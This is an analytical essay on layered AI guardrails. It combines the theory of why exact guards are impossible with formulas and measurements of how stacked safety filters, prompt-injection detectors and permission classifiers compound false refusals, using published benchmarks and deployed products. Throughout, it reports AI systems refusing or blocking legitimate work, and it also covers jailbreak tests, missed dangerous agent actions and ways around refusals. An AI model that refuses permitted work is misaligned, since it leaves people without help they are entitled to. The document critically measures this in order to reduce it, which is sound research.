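A ban on programs that would delete a file when run is undecidable, unlike a ban on a list of phrases. Suppose a program runs a long computation and deletes a file if the computation ever ends. To judge the program, a guard would have to determine whether the computation ends, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for all computations.

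The limit also applies to guards that make random choices. For an undecidable policy, every such guard gives the wrong verdict on some text with probability at least one half. Otherwise, a program could calculate the more likely verdict for each text and always be right. Majority voting among repeated verdicts has the same limit. Yagubyan found that 11 votes were enough on average to match the majority of 50 votes with 95 percent probability, but a stable majority can still be wrong.

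Amer and colleagues note limits to what follows from the theorem. Real systems limit the length of a reply, which leaves finitely many possible texts, so an exact guard exists in principle even if nobody knows how to build it. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error. For any distribution of texts and any error rate above zero, there is a guard that stops every forbidden text and wrongly refuses permitted ones less often than that rate. It passes the permitted texts in some large finite set of common texts and refuses everything else. However, a low average error offers little reassurance against attackers, because they choose their texts deliberately.

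The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a company's filter refuses 5 percent of legitimate requests. Everyday mistakes have more ordinary causes. A word like "harmful" leaves many cases open, whereas the theorem assumes a policy that precisely defines which texts are forbidden. Classifiers also misjudge cases that any person would find easy.

The theorem is more useful as advice about where to put a control. No guard can determine from a program's text whether it will ever delete a file, but a monitor that watches the program run can stop it just before it deletes one. The monitor doesn't need to predict anything, so it can enforce a ban on deleting files exactly, provided it sees every action and can stop each one. This condition is almost the same as Gu and Zhu's requirement that nothing bypass the gate. If the harm is in handing over a text with a forbidden meaning, the monitor has to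 judge the text before releasing it and faces the same limit as a guard.

### Exact and cautious guards in a stack

Exactness survives stacking. Suppose each guard i refuses exactly the texts in its own policy Xᵢ. Under the veto rule, the stack refuses a text when at least one guard does, so it refuses exactly

X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ,

which is the joint policy. A hundred exact guards make no more wrong refusals than one.

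Cautious guards behave differently. Suppose guard i refuses everything in Xᵢ and also a set Eᵢ of texts that its policy permits. The stack's wrongful refusals are then

(E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ) \ (X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ),

which means everything that some guard refuses by mistake and no policy forbids. A second guard for the same policy can only add to this set. A guard for a new policy can also shrink it slightly, because the new policy may forbid a few texts that another guard was refusing by mistake. How fast the set grows in practice depends on how much the guards' mistakes overlap.

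Exact guards can still conflict, as Rules A and B do in the account example. Measuring each guard's accuracy would not reveal the conflict, even with unlimited test data.

### What to prove and what to measure

The dividing line runs between verdicts that depend on recorded facts and verdicts that depend on the meaning of a text.

| Part of the stack | What the verdict depends on | Suitable method |
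|---|---|---|
| Rules about tool calls and their order | Tool names, arguments, earlier calls | Formal conflict check |
| Approvals and budgets | Counts of approvals and calls | Formal conflict check |
| Rule with a threshold for a classifier's score | A recorded number that an AI model produced | Formal check of the rule, repeated tests of the score |
| Input and output classifiers, trained refusals | The meaning of a text | Repeated tests on legitimate and harmful requests |

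Mixed rules of the third type are already in use. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes an AWS feature that lets a Cedar policy allow or deny a call based on a guardrail's confidence score. A formal check can detect a rule that no score would satisfy, but it can't predict whether legitimate calls will get passing scores.

For rules about tool calls, formal methods can improve both safety and usefulness. In *Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026), an agent writes a plan before it calls any tools. A program then checks that the plan follows the rules and that every step before the end has at least one open branch. The second condition rules out deadlocks in the plan, but it would not by itself rule out an endless loop, and a plan may end by declining the request. While the agent works, a monitor blocks any call that breaks a rule,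 and the agent checks the plan for another way to proceed. On 207 tasks with four models, the agents broke no rules, and their success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative method.

These guarantees cover only rules that can be checked against a record of tool calls, and He and colleagues checked the formal versions by hand. That check matters because a person or an AI model has to interpret a written policy to translate it into formal rules. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that extracts rules from written policies and looks for structural defects. It repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. Some of the airline rules set a condition that no available tool could meet. One type of repair replaces a condition with a broader one that lacks an exemption in the original, so the repaired rule refuses more than the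 policy was meant to. Formal rules therefore also need to be tested with legitimate requests to catch translation mistakes.

### Using the theory to locate failures

A conflict check can't predict what a classifier will do, but it can show where the classifier's mistakes matter most. The builder first searches forward, assuming that the classifier may admit anything, to find every state the agent might reach. The builder then searches backward from completion twice:

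- The first search uses every step that the formal rules permit. If it misses a state, the agent is stuck there however good the classifier is, so the fault lies in the rules or the workflow.
- The second search leaves out every step that the classifier has to approve. If only this search misses a state, finishing from there depends on the classifier, and a persistent wrong refusal can end the task.

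If an AI filter judges every update in the version of the account example where Rule A keeps its own record, the first backward search reaches every state that the agent can reach. The second finds only "updated", because every route ends with an update. The builder should therefore test the filter heavily on legitimate updates. In a shop that can pay refunds by voucher, card or bank transfer, a filter that judges only vouchers would be much less critical, because the agent could still use the other two methods.

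The second search is necessary because ordinary nonblocking counts a route through a classifier even if the classifier approves the step only once in a million tries. A builder who relied on the standard check alone could pass a stack that almost never works. The model also needs updating whenever someone retrains the classifier to judge different calls.

The strongest argument against applying the theory to learned filters is that many of their failures involve no sequence of events to analyse. When a classifier wrongly refuses a nurse's question about painkillers, there is only one request and one verdict, so modelling the refusal as a plant with two states adds nothing. The useful facts are how often such refusals happen, whom they affect and which filter causes them, all of which have to be measured.

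## How much overrefusal does each added filter cause?

Developers usually measure false refusals for one filter at a time. A builder who stacks several filters needs the joint rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that at least one filter refuses. The separate rates limit the joint rate but don't determine it.

Let fᵢ be the false refusal rate of filter i, and F the joint rate under the veto rule. The stack refuses everything that any filter refuses, so F is at least as large as the largest fᵢ. It also can't exceed the sum of the rates, and it reaches that sum only if no two filters ever refuse the same legitimate request. Therefore

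max(f₁, …, fₙ) ≤ F ≤ min(1, f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

If the filters err independently, a legitimate request passes all of them with probability (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ), so

F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ).

If five filters each refuse 2 percent of legitimate requests, together they refuse between 2 and 10 percent. If their errors are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. This is close to the upper limit because independent filters with low error rates rarely refuse the same request.

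The overrefusal that a filter adds is the share of legitimate requests that it alone refuses. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports what happened when one detector was added to a set of prompt-injection detectors, which look for planted instructions. On 339 harmless prompts, false alarms rose from 3 to 13. On another benchmark, the original set already flagged 31.8 percent of the harmless cases, and the new detector didn't change that figure. The amount of overrefusal a filter adds can therefore vary with the kind of traffic.

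### Tasks with many actions

The formula also applies to a single stack that judges many actions in a row. If it wrongly refuses 0.5 percent of an agent's actions, independently each time, then it interrupts

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent

of tasks that take 100 actions. If five independent filters each have that error rate, they interrupt 92 percent. To interrupt no more than 5 percent of such tasks, the whole stack could wrongly refuse only about one action in 2,000. An interrupted task hasn't necessarily failed, since the agent may find another route, but each interruption costs at least a retry.

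*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares false alarms on single tool outputs with their effect on whole tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the detector Wolf Defender flagged 0.9 percent of harmless outputs and would have stopped 3.1 percent of tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1 percent and would have stopped 69.1 percent. Both results fit the formula for a task with three or four independent outputs. A third detector, PIGuard, flagged nearly as many outputs as ProtectAI v2 but would have stopped only 59.8 percent of tasks. Its false alarms may have clustered in the same tasks, although the margins of error overlap.

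How often a detector flagged ordinary text did not predict how often it flagged agents' tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5 percent of web pages and 1.2 percent of emails, but 66.9 percent of the tool outputs in a second agent benchmark. The flagged outputs contained no instructions, and a typical one confirmed a password change.

### Overlapping mistakes

A second filter adds little overrefusal if it refuses the same legitimate requests as the first, but it also adds little protection if it misses the same harmful ones.

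Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two safeguards that face the same input. If they err with probabilities e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both err with probability

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

A harmful request gets through only if both filters miss it, so the pair's miss rate is the probability that both miss. A legitimate request is refused if either filter refuses it, so the pair's false refusal rate is the sum of the individual rates, e₁ + e₂, minus the probability that both refuse. The table applies the formula to two filters that each refuse 2 percent of legitimate requests and miss 10 percent of harmful ones.

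| Correlation of errors | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful requests admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.0% |

In the last row, the second filter costs no legitimate requests and stops no harmful ones.

The correlation between two filters' errors can differ for legitimate and harmful requests. Ideally, the filters would refuse the same legitimate requests but miss different harmful ones. But shared training data can cause both kinds of overlap, so builders have to measure each one separately.

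Mistakes can also overlap when the filters have nothing in common, simply because some requests look riskier than others. Suppose a tenth of legitimate traffic looks risky, and each of five filters refuses 20 percent of those requests and nothing else. Each filter still has an overall false refusal rate of 2 percent. If the filters judge the risky-looking requests independently, the joint rate is

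0.1 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 6.7 percent,

compared with 9.6 percent in the earlier example. But the stack refuses 67 percent of the risky-looking requests. People whose work consists of such requests, like the hospital engineer who asks about security flaws, bear the entire cost. A low average can hide a system that is almost useless to them.

### A stack that refused more than its parts

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested these calculations on a real stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. They ran each safeguard alone and then all seven together. They used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, and 400 from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. They counted a prompt as refused if it got no answer, whether a filter stopped it or the model declined.

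| Safeguard | How it works | Refused, 100 matched prompts | Refused, 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model's own refusals | 8% | 16% |
| Likelihood filter | Refuses text that the model finds improbable | 8% | 16% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Refuses text with unusual surface patterns | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies the model's activations at an early layer | 15% | 17% |
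| Perturbation aggregator | Alters characters in four copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the answers | 20% | 31% |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies the activations at a middle layer | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | A separate AI model judges the prompt and the reply | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | An added instruction makes the model readier to refuse | 39% | 86% |
| At least one safeguard, each run alone | Calculated from the separate runs | 60% | 90% |
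| All seven together | Measured | 83% | 99.5% |

The stack refused 83 of the 100 matched prompts. When the safeguards were tested alone, at least one refused 60 of these, but all of them allowed the other 23. If any safeguard could veto a prompt and its verdicts didn't change when stacked, the stack would have refused only the 60. On OR-Bench, the stack refused 398 of 400 prompts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed trace the extra refusals to two safeguards that alter the model's input rather than issue verdicts. The refusal-priming prompt adds an instruction that makes the model more likely to refuse, and the perturbation aggregator garbles the request. In the full stack, the model receives both changes at once and may refuse even if it would have answered with only one of them. The probes then read activations that these changes have already altered.

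This explanation is plausible, but the benign tests don't isolate it. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran them only on the full stack and on a version without the guard model, and both setups included the two safeguards in question. A test with just those two safeguards would show how many of the 23 refusals they cause by themselves.

Interactions between layers can also reduce overrefusal. If one layer deletes personal names, a later layer that would have refused the text because of those names may let it through. Once any layer changes the prompt or how the model generates its reply, the layers' separate false refusal rates no longer set an upper or lower bound on the combined rate.

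### Counting the model's own refusals once

Alotaibi and Ahmed also calculated that if the seven safeguards refused independently, their joint refusal rate for the 100 matched prompts would be 81 percent. In the separate runs, at least one safeguard refused only 60 percent of the prompts, so they concluded that the safeguards' false refusals overlap considerably.

However, the independence figure counts the model's own refusals seven times. The model refuses 8 percent of the prompts without any safeguard, and each safeguard's rate includes that 8 percent. The likelihood filter, for example, stopped none of the matched prompts, but the calculation treats it as an independent filter that refuses 8 percent.

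To count these refusals once, start with the 92 percent of prompts that the model answers by itself. Of these, the share that still gets an answer with safeguard i is (1 − fᵢ)/0.92, assuming that no safeguard makes the model answer a prompt it would otherwise refuse. For the two surface filters, this share is 1, as it should be. If the safeguards' own refusals are independent, the joint rate is

F = 1 − 0.92 × (1 − f₁)/0.92 × … × (1 − f₇)/0.92 ≈ 0.68.

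This correction weakens Alotaibi and Ahmed's conclusion about overlap, shrinking the gap they attribute to it from 21 percentage points to 8. Their 95 percent interval around the 60 percent figure runs from 50 to 69 percent, wide enough to include the remaining gap, so there is little evidence that the refusals added by the safeguards overlap at all. The correction strengthens their conclusion about OR-Bench, where it lowers the independence figure from 97 to 92 percent, close to the 90 percent from the separate runs.

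The effect of assembling the stack, however, looks larger after the correction, because the measured 83 percent is 15 points above the corrected independence figure but only 2 points above the original one.

### How far these results carry over

Vicuna-7B is small and more than three years old, and current models may react quite differently to an added instruction or a few altered characters. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test on Llama-2-7b-chat, another 2023 model, but it refused half of the matched prompts and 88 percent of the OR-Bench prompts without any safeguards. With all seven safeguards, it refused every prompt in both sets. It had also refused every matched prompt in at least one of the runs with a single safeguard, so the Llama results can't show how refusals combine.

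Overrefusal is also lower in everyday use than on these prompts, because the prompts all come from sets designed to resemble harmful requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the adjustable safeguards to block about 1 percent of general instructions. At that setting, the middle-layer probe blocked 1.8 percent of those instructions but 26 percent of the matched harmless prompts.

The 83 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often a deployed stack would refuse. The 23 extra refusals are more informative, because they show that a builder who knows exactly which prompts each safeguard refuses alone can still underestimate overrefusal.

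### What the overrefusal benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks test for overrefusal with harmless prompts that a filter is likely to misjudge. One example is "How can I not bomb the test at school?" (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, 2026). XSTest has 450 prompts, but only the 250 safe ones count towards its overrefusal score (*Safety for Whom?*, 2026). OR-Bench has the same purpose but contains far more prompts.

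NotInject uses 339 harmless prompts containing words that often appear in prompt injections, such as "ignore", to test whether a detector wrongly blocks them. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) explains that this test is needed because a detector tested only on attacks and ordinary text may look strong while it blocks realistic harmless prompts.

Results for current guard models vary greatly between test sets. *PGuard* (Alibaba, November 2026) compares several guards on XSTest, OR-Bench and two sets of more ordinary prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) adds results for NotInject and for PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The table shows how often two widely used guards flagged harmless prompts.

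| Test set | Contents | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Ordinary instructions | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| WildChat | Real conversations with ChatGPT | 5.5% | 13.0% |
| XSTest | Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones | 1.1% | 12.9% |
| OR-Bench | Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| PHTest | Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones | 23.0% | 19.8% |
| NotInject, one trigger word | Harmless prompts with injection vocabulary | 0.9% | 0% |
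| NotInject, three trigger words | Harmless prompts with injection vocabulary | 2.7% | 3.5% |

Qwen3Guard ran in its strict mode, which also flags controversial content. *PGuard* treats WildChat as benign traffic, but real conversations include some harmful requests, so some of the flags may have been correct.

On XSTest, WildGuard looks about twelve times better than Qwen3Guard, but it does slightly worse on OR-Bench and PHTest, so a builder who compares them on a single benchmark could easily be misled. Small differences on XSTest also mean little because the set is small. Islam and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 4.0 percent for their guard and 4.8 percent for the slower guard it learned from, which writes out its reasoning, but the gap between them is only two prompts.

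The same guard from Islam and colleagues wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the safe prompts in one general safety dataset, 6 percent in another and 40 percent in a third. Its training data came from the same source as the 6 percent set. Part of the difference may be that the datasets use different definitions of "unsafe", in which case some of the "false" positives reflect a different policy.

For most guards, checking the reply causes fewer false refusals than checking the prompt. In *PGuard*'s comparison, Qwen3Guard's average false refusal rate on XSTest and OR-Bench fell from 10.3 percent for prompts to 1.6 percent for replies. A harmless reply probably resolves much of the doubt that an ambiguous question creates. Another guard, PolyGuard, was an exception, flagging 3.8 percent of the XSTest prompts and 21.8 percent of the replies.

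### More trigger words, more false alarms

NotInject has equal groups of prompts with one, two and three trigger words, so it can show how a guard responds as the number of trigger words increases. Lek and colleagues found that IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 1.8 percent of the prompts with one trigger word, 5.3 percent with two and 10.6 percent with three. Qwen3Guard flagged 0, 0.9 and 3.5 percent. Two guards, including the one that Lek and colleagues designed partly to avoid this problem, flagged none. Each group has only 113 prompts, so one prompt changes the rate by almost a percentage point, but Granite Guardian's rise from 2 false alarms to 12 is hard to attribute to chance.

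Reports about prompt injection contain many trigger words, so the filter is most likely to block the documents that a security team most needs to process.

Changing a filter's threshold may not reduce overrefusal much. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on difficult harmless text and looked for thresholds that would reduce false alarms while keeping the F1 score at 0.95 or higher. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. At every such threshold, all the detectors still flagged well over 10 percent of the difficult harmless text from outside sources. The strongest detector made its remaining mistakes with high confidence, so retrying the same text would be unlikely to help either.

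Training on harmless text that contains trigger words nearly eliminated false alarms on the benchmark's own curated prompts, but most false alarms on text from outside sources remained. A better score on a known overrefusal benchmark may therefore overstate the improvement users will notice.

### From benchmark scores to everyday cost

Benchmarks of risky-looking prompts help find weaknesses, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will be wrongly refused. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, that refused fewer than 1 percent of ordinary questions about science, mathematics and programming. On XSTest, a benchmark of risky-looking prompts, they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points over the undefended model's.

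To estimate the everyday rate, a builder also needs to know how much of the traffic looks risky. If this share is q, the overall false refusal rate is

q × (rate on risky-looking requests) + (1 − q) × (rate on other requests).

Suppose the stack refuses 10 percent of legitimate requests that look risky and 0.5 percent of other legitimate requests. If 2 percent of a cooking assistant's legitimate traffic looks risky, its overall false refusal rate is about 0.7 percent. A tool for security analysts with the same filters, where 60 percent of legitimate traffic looks risky, would have a rate of 6.2 percent. A false refusal rate measured on someone else's product is therefore of limited use.

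### How to test a whole stack

A good test uses legitimate tasks in roughly the proportions the system will meet in practice, and runs them from start to finish with every layer switched on. It should measure how often the stack intervenes and how often the tasks succeed. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for business agents, defines both measures. Any unnecessary refusal, rewrite or escalation counts as a false positive, and the task success rate is the share of harmless workflows that the agent completes under the guardrail. If an agent works around a wrong refusal and completes the workflow, the refusal counts as a false positive and the workflow still counts as a success.

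*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports both false-positive rates and task completion for agents that carry out physical tasks. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 61.9 percent of the safe tasks. Adding EMBGuard, a guardrail that checked the agent's plans, reduced completion to 45.2 percent, with a false-positive rate of 26.8 percent. When EMBGuard could also see the agent's camera image, the false-positive rate was 18.1 percent and completion was 50.7 percent.

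These figures almost exactly match what would happen if every false alarm ended the task and had no other effect. Multiplying 61.9 percent by the share of tasks without a false alarm gives 45.3 and 50.7 percent. So the agents rarely recovered from a wrong refusal, and the refused tasks were about as feasible as the rest.

The false-positive rate also depended on where the guardrail was applied. Llama Guard's rate was 2.7 percent when it checked the agent's input and 18.4 percent when it checked the plan. A detailed plan contains verbs that may look dangerous out of context, such as "cut" or "heat".

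A refusal can also prevent more work than the step it blocks. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes 300 runs of a coding agent with 15 guardrails. In 55 of them, the agent left undone some harmless work that it could have completed independently. In many of these runs, the guardrail correctly stopped something unsafe, but the agent then abandoned the safe parts of the task too. A count of wrong refusals would not include those runs, because the refusals themselves were correct.

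A test with few tasks can also miss overrefusal. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) counts a task as a false positive if a defence refuses needlessly even once during it. On 50 harmless tasks, two defences had no false positives, while a third, MAGE, had them in 3 of 10 database tasks and 2 of 10 command-line tasks. But even with no false positives in 50 tasks, the true rate could be almost 6 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a stack disrupts fewer than 1 percent of tasks, a tester needs about 300 tasks with no false positives.

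### Finding the layer responsible

The next step is to work out which layers cause the refusals. When a guard blocks, it usually replaces the model's reply with a fixed text. Testers can search for that exact text to count these blocks separately from the model's own refusals, as Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%*.

If a stack stops at the first refusal, this method attributes the refusal only to the layer that issued it, even though a later layer might have refused the same request. When layers only give verdicts, a tester can run every layer on every request and record the results before applying the veto. Those results show which requests only one layer refused.

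Layers that change the prompt or the generation need a different test because their effects appear only when the system runs. The tester removes one layer at a time, repeats the same tasks and compares the results with those of the full stack. Each version should run several times because the agent's choices and the classifiers' outputs can vary between runs.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results for the guard model show how much the answer depends on the comparison:

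- Added to the bare model, it raises the refusal rate on the matched prompts from 8 to 26 percent, or by 18 points.
- Added to the separate results for the other six safeguards, it raises the share of prompts that at least one refuses from 56 to 60 percent, or by 4 points.
- Added to the other six in the assembled stack, it raises the measured rate from 82 to 83 percent, or by 1 point.

The last figure indicates whether removing the guard model would help users of this stack. It amounts to a net difference of one refusal in a sample of only 100 prompts. Removing the guard would barely reduce overrefusal, because the rest of the stack already refuses nearly everything that the guard wrongly refuses.

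Removing layers one at a time can miss redundant causes of overrefusal. If two filters refuse the same legitimate requests, removing either one changes nothing, so both seem harmless unless the tester removes them together. Interactions between layers can instead cause overcounting. If the 23 extra refusals in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack occur only when the refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator are both present, removing either one would eliminate all 23, and adding the two results would count them twice.

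Testing every combination would settle such questions, but seven layers have 128 combinations. Testers can run fewer tests by first removing one layer at a time, then testing pairs that refuse many of the same requests and pairs in which one layer changes the other's input. They should repeat these tests with harmful requests, because a layer that causes many wrong refusals may also be the only one that stops a particular attack.

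## What do deployed guardrail stacks show?

Companies' documents from 2025 and 2026 describe plenty of overrefusal and very little conflict. The clearest conflict is in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where one safety filter can stop another from giving a command the approval it needs, although neither has judged the command unsafe. Anthropic explains how this happens and how to get out of it, but gives no figures for how often it occurs.

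### Misuse classifiers around a frontier model

Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models to detect four subjects: offensive cybersecurity, biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and a few specialised tasks in building frontier language models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A user can therefore get a refusal because of text someone else wrote.

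A single classifier can stop Fable from answering, as under the veto rule, but in Anthropic's apps the user usually still gets an answer. Through what Anthropic calls a fallback, the system sends the request to a less capable model, Opus 5 for biology and chemistry or Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity, and labels the reply with that model's name. The request goes unanswered only if the second model's safeguards also block it. The user can then reword the message, and defensive security workers can apply to a verification programme.

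After a fallback, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, and Fable's classifiers may then flag the same text again if it is still there. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic handles flagged requests to Opus 5 in much the same way, so a request can fall back more than one step.

Developers who call Fable from their own software get no fallback unless they set one up. The refusal arrives as a technically successful response with the stop reason "refusal", so a program that checks only for errors could treat it as a finished answer. Anthropic explains that the model's own refusals carry the same stop reason, but that a second field names the classifier that fired. Developers can use that field to count refusals by layer in their traffic, without searching for the fixed text of a refusal message.

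Anthropic's published figures are much coarser. *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you* (Toohey, 2026) reports that, at the launch in June, Anthropic said fallbacks happened in "less than 5% of sessions" and the filters would "sometimes catch harmless requests". The 5 percent figure combines correct and wrong refusals. It also averages over all users, while Anthropic tells people who do routine security work to expect "high fallback rates". The hospital engineer who wants to patch an appointment server belongs to this group.

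Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before the model has written anything, to make coordinated attacks more expensive. It charges only for refusals about biology, model copying and frontier model development, where it says its false positive rates were lowest as of September. Cybersecurity is not on that list, so wrong refusals are presumably more common there. Anthropic gives no figures for these rates, and it does not say how many legitimate requests the model refuses because of its own training.

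When Fable launched, Anthropic deliberately refused almost all biology queries. In August, it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in Anthropic's testing. Fable now answers many more questions about symptoms, lab results and clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional drug development. The 85 percent is a relative reduction, so we can't tell from it what share of legitimate biology questions the classifier still refuses. Part of the improvement came from a change in policy, since Anthropic had meant to refuse many of the harmless questions it now lets through.

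Anthropic defended the broad launch filter on the grounds that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. A broad filter burdens people who work in the filtered subjects while the classifiers are immature, whereas a delay makes everyone wait. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for slower development of frontier AI, although he still considered stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable.

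Fable's launch also showed that a filter can be hard to study when users can't see it act. Anthropic at first hid its safeguards for frontier model development from users. It reversed course in June, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced. The company explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones could be narrower and cause "very few false positives". But it called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff". If users don't know that a filter has intervened, they can't report or work around its mistakes, and they may blame the model for a poor answer.

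A company spokesperson also acknowledged that the safeguards had been too strict, according to Silicon Canals. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a user whose Claude Code sessions switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn, even when the only input was "hello!". Another user reported a refusal to help edit a security architect's résumé. These are users' bug reports, and the "hello!" case may have been a software fault. The reports contain no evidence of a conflict between layers.

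### Permission classifiers in coding agents

In Claude Code's auto mode, the first step that applies to a call decides the outcome. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the steps in order: the user's rules, automatic approval for reading files and for editing them inside the project, and then the classifier. This is looser than a pure veto, because a narrow rule that allows one test command lets that command skip the classifier.

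The classifier has two stages. A fast first stage flags suspicious calls, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged ones. The classifier refuses a call only if both stages flag it. The second stage therefore reduces wrong refusals but increases misses, the opposite of what adding a filter usually does. Anthropic published measurements of both effects in March.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
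|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly refused, in 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 from real sessions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

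The 0.4 percent comes from real work, so it is more informative than a benchmark score, but it may be out of date. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and made the classifier refuse many more kinds of action, such as changing DNS records or disabling a test that checks a security feature. Anthropic has also relaxed some rules, including one against pushing code directly to a project's main branch.

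A new customer may also see more refusals than Anthropic's staff did. By default, the classifier trusts only the agent's working folder and the code repositories already linked to that folder. Anthropic warns that the classifier will therefore block routine actions, such as writing to a team's cloud storage, until someone lists that storage as trusted.

At the payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May included at least one refusal, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work, but the figure doesn't separate correct refusals from mistakes. If the classifier wrongly refused 0.4 percent of harmless calls, independently each time, a session with about 26 such calls would have a 10 percent chance of at least one wrong refusal. Wrong refusals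 could therefore account for most of Gusto's figure or very little of it.

A stress test produced much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how many objects an action could affect and how risky the environment was. Claude Opus, with human checks, judged which of the agent's 253 attempted actions exceeded its authority. Auto mode refused 22 of the 111 legitimate actions (19.8 percent) and let through 115 of the 142 that exceeded the agent's authority (81 percent).

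Among the 160 actions in the classifier's own tier, auto mode wrongly refused 22 of the 69 legitimate ones (31.9 percent) and missed 64 of the other 91 (70.3 percent). All the wrong refusals came from this tier. The remaining 51 misses were in tiers that auto mode approves without consulting the classifier, so a better classifier would not have caught them.

The rates of 0.4 and 19.8 percent differ mostly because one test covered ordinary work by Anthropic's staff, while the stress test concentrated on requests in which the limits of the agent's authority mattered. A company that often gives agents vague instructions should expect a rate between the two.

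Other published tests of auto mode measured only protection. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic slipped one dangerous command into each session. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic also commissioned a comparison that counted successful attacks on auto mode and on Auto-review, a similar mode in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Neither test shows which of the two agents wrongly refuses more harmless commands.

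After a refusal, the user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent denials. In March, the agent's error message included the reason for the refusal, but in most sessions it is now just "Blocked by classifier". Sankar and colleagues found that agents made fewer blocked calls when the guardrail's message included the broken rule and a hint, so the shorter message may cause some extra retries.

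Anthropic has also changed what happens when an unattended run reaches the limit of three refusals in a row or twenty in total. The run used to end, but now the agent keeps working without the refused action. It can still finish the parts of the task that don't depend on that action, but some livelocks that the old rule would have ended can now continue.

### Cloud content filters in early 2025

Cloud platforms that host language models usually offer filters for prompts and replies. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, by Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares the filters on three of these platforms. Unit 42 finished testing before 10 March 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how the platforms behave today.

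Unit 42 put the same language model behind each platform's filters and set every filter to its strictest level. It then sent 1,000 harmless prompts, including encyclopedia questions, math problems, and requests for code reviews and images. Some of these contained words such as "kill" or "drugs" in an innocent sense. It also sent 123 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), all of which had worked in earlier tests.

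| Platform | Harmless prompts refused by the input filter | Replies to harmless prompts refused by the output filter | Jailbreaks refused by the input filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1,000 | 0 | 65 of 123 |
| 2 | 6 of 1,000 | 2 | 112 of 123 |
| 3 | 131 of 1,000 | 0 | 114 of 123 |

Platform 3 stopped two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but refused 125 more harmless prompts. Of the 131 harmless prompts it refused, 95 were math questions and 25 were code review requests. The only harmless prompts that the other two platforms' input filters refused were also code review requests. Platform 3's errors would have made it close to unusable for a tutoring product but might hardly have affected a travel guide.

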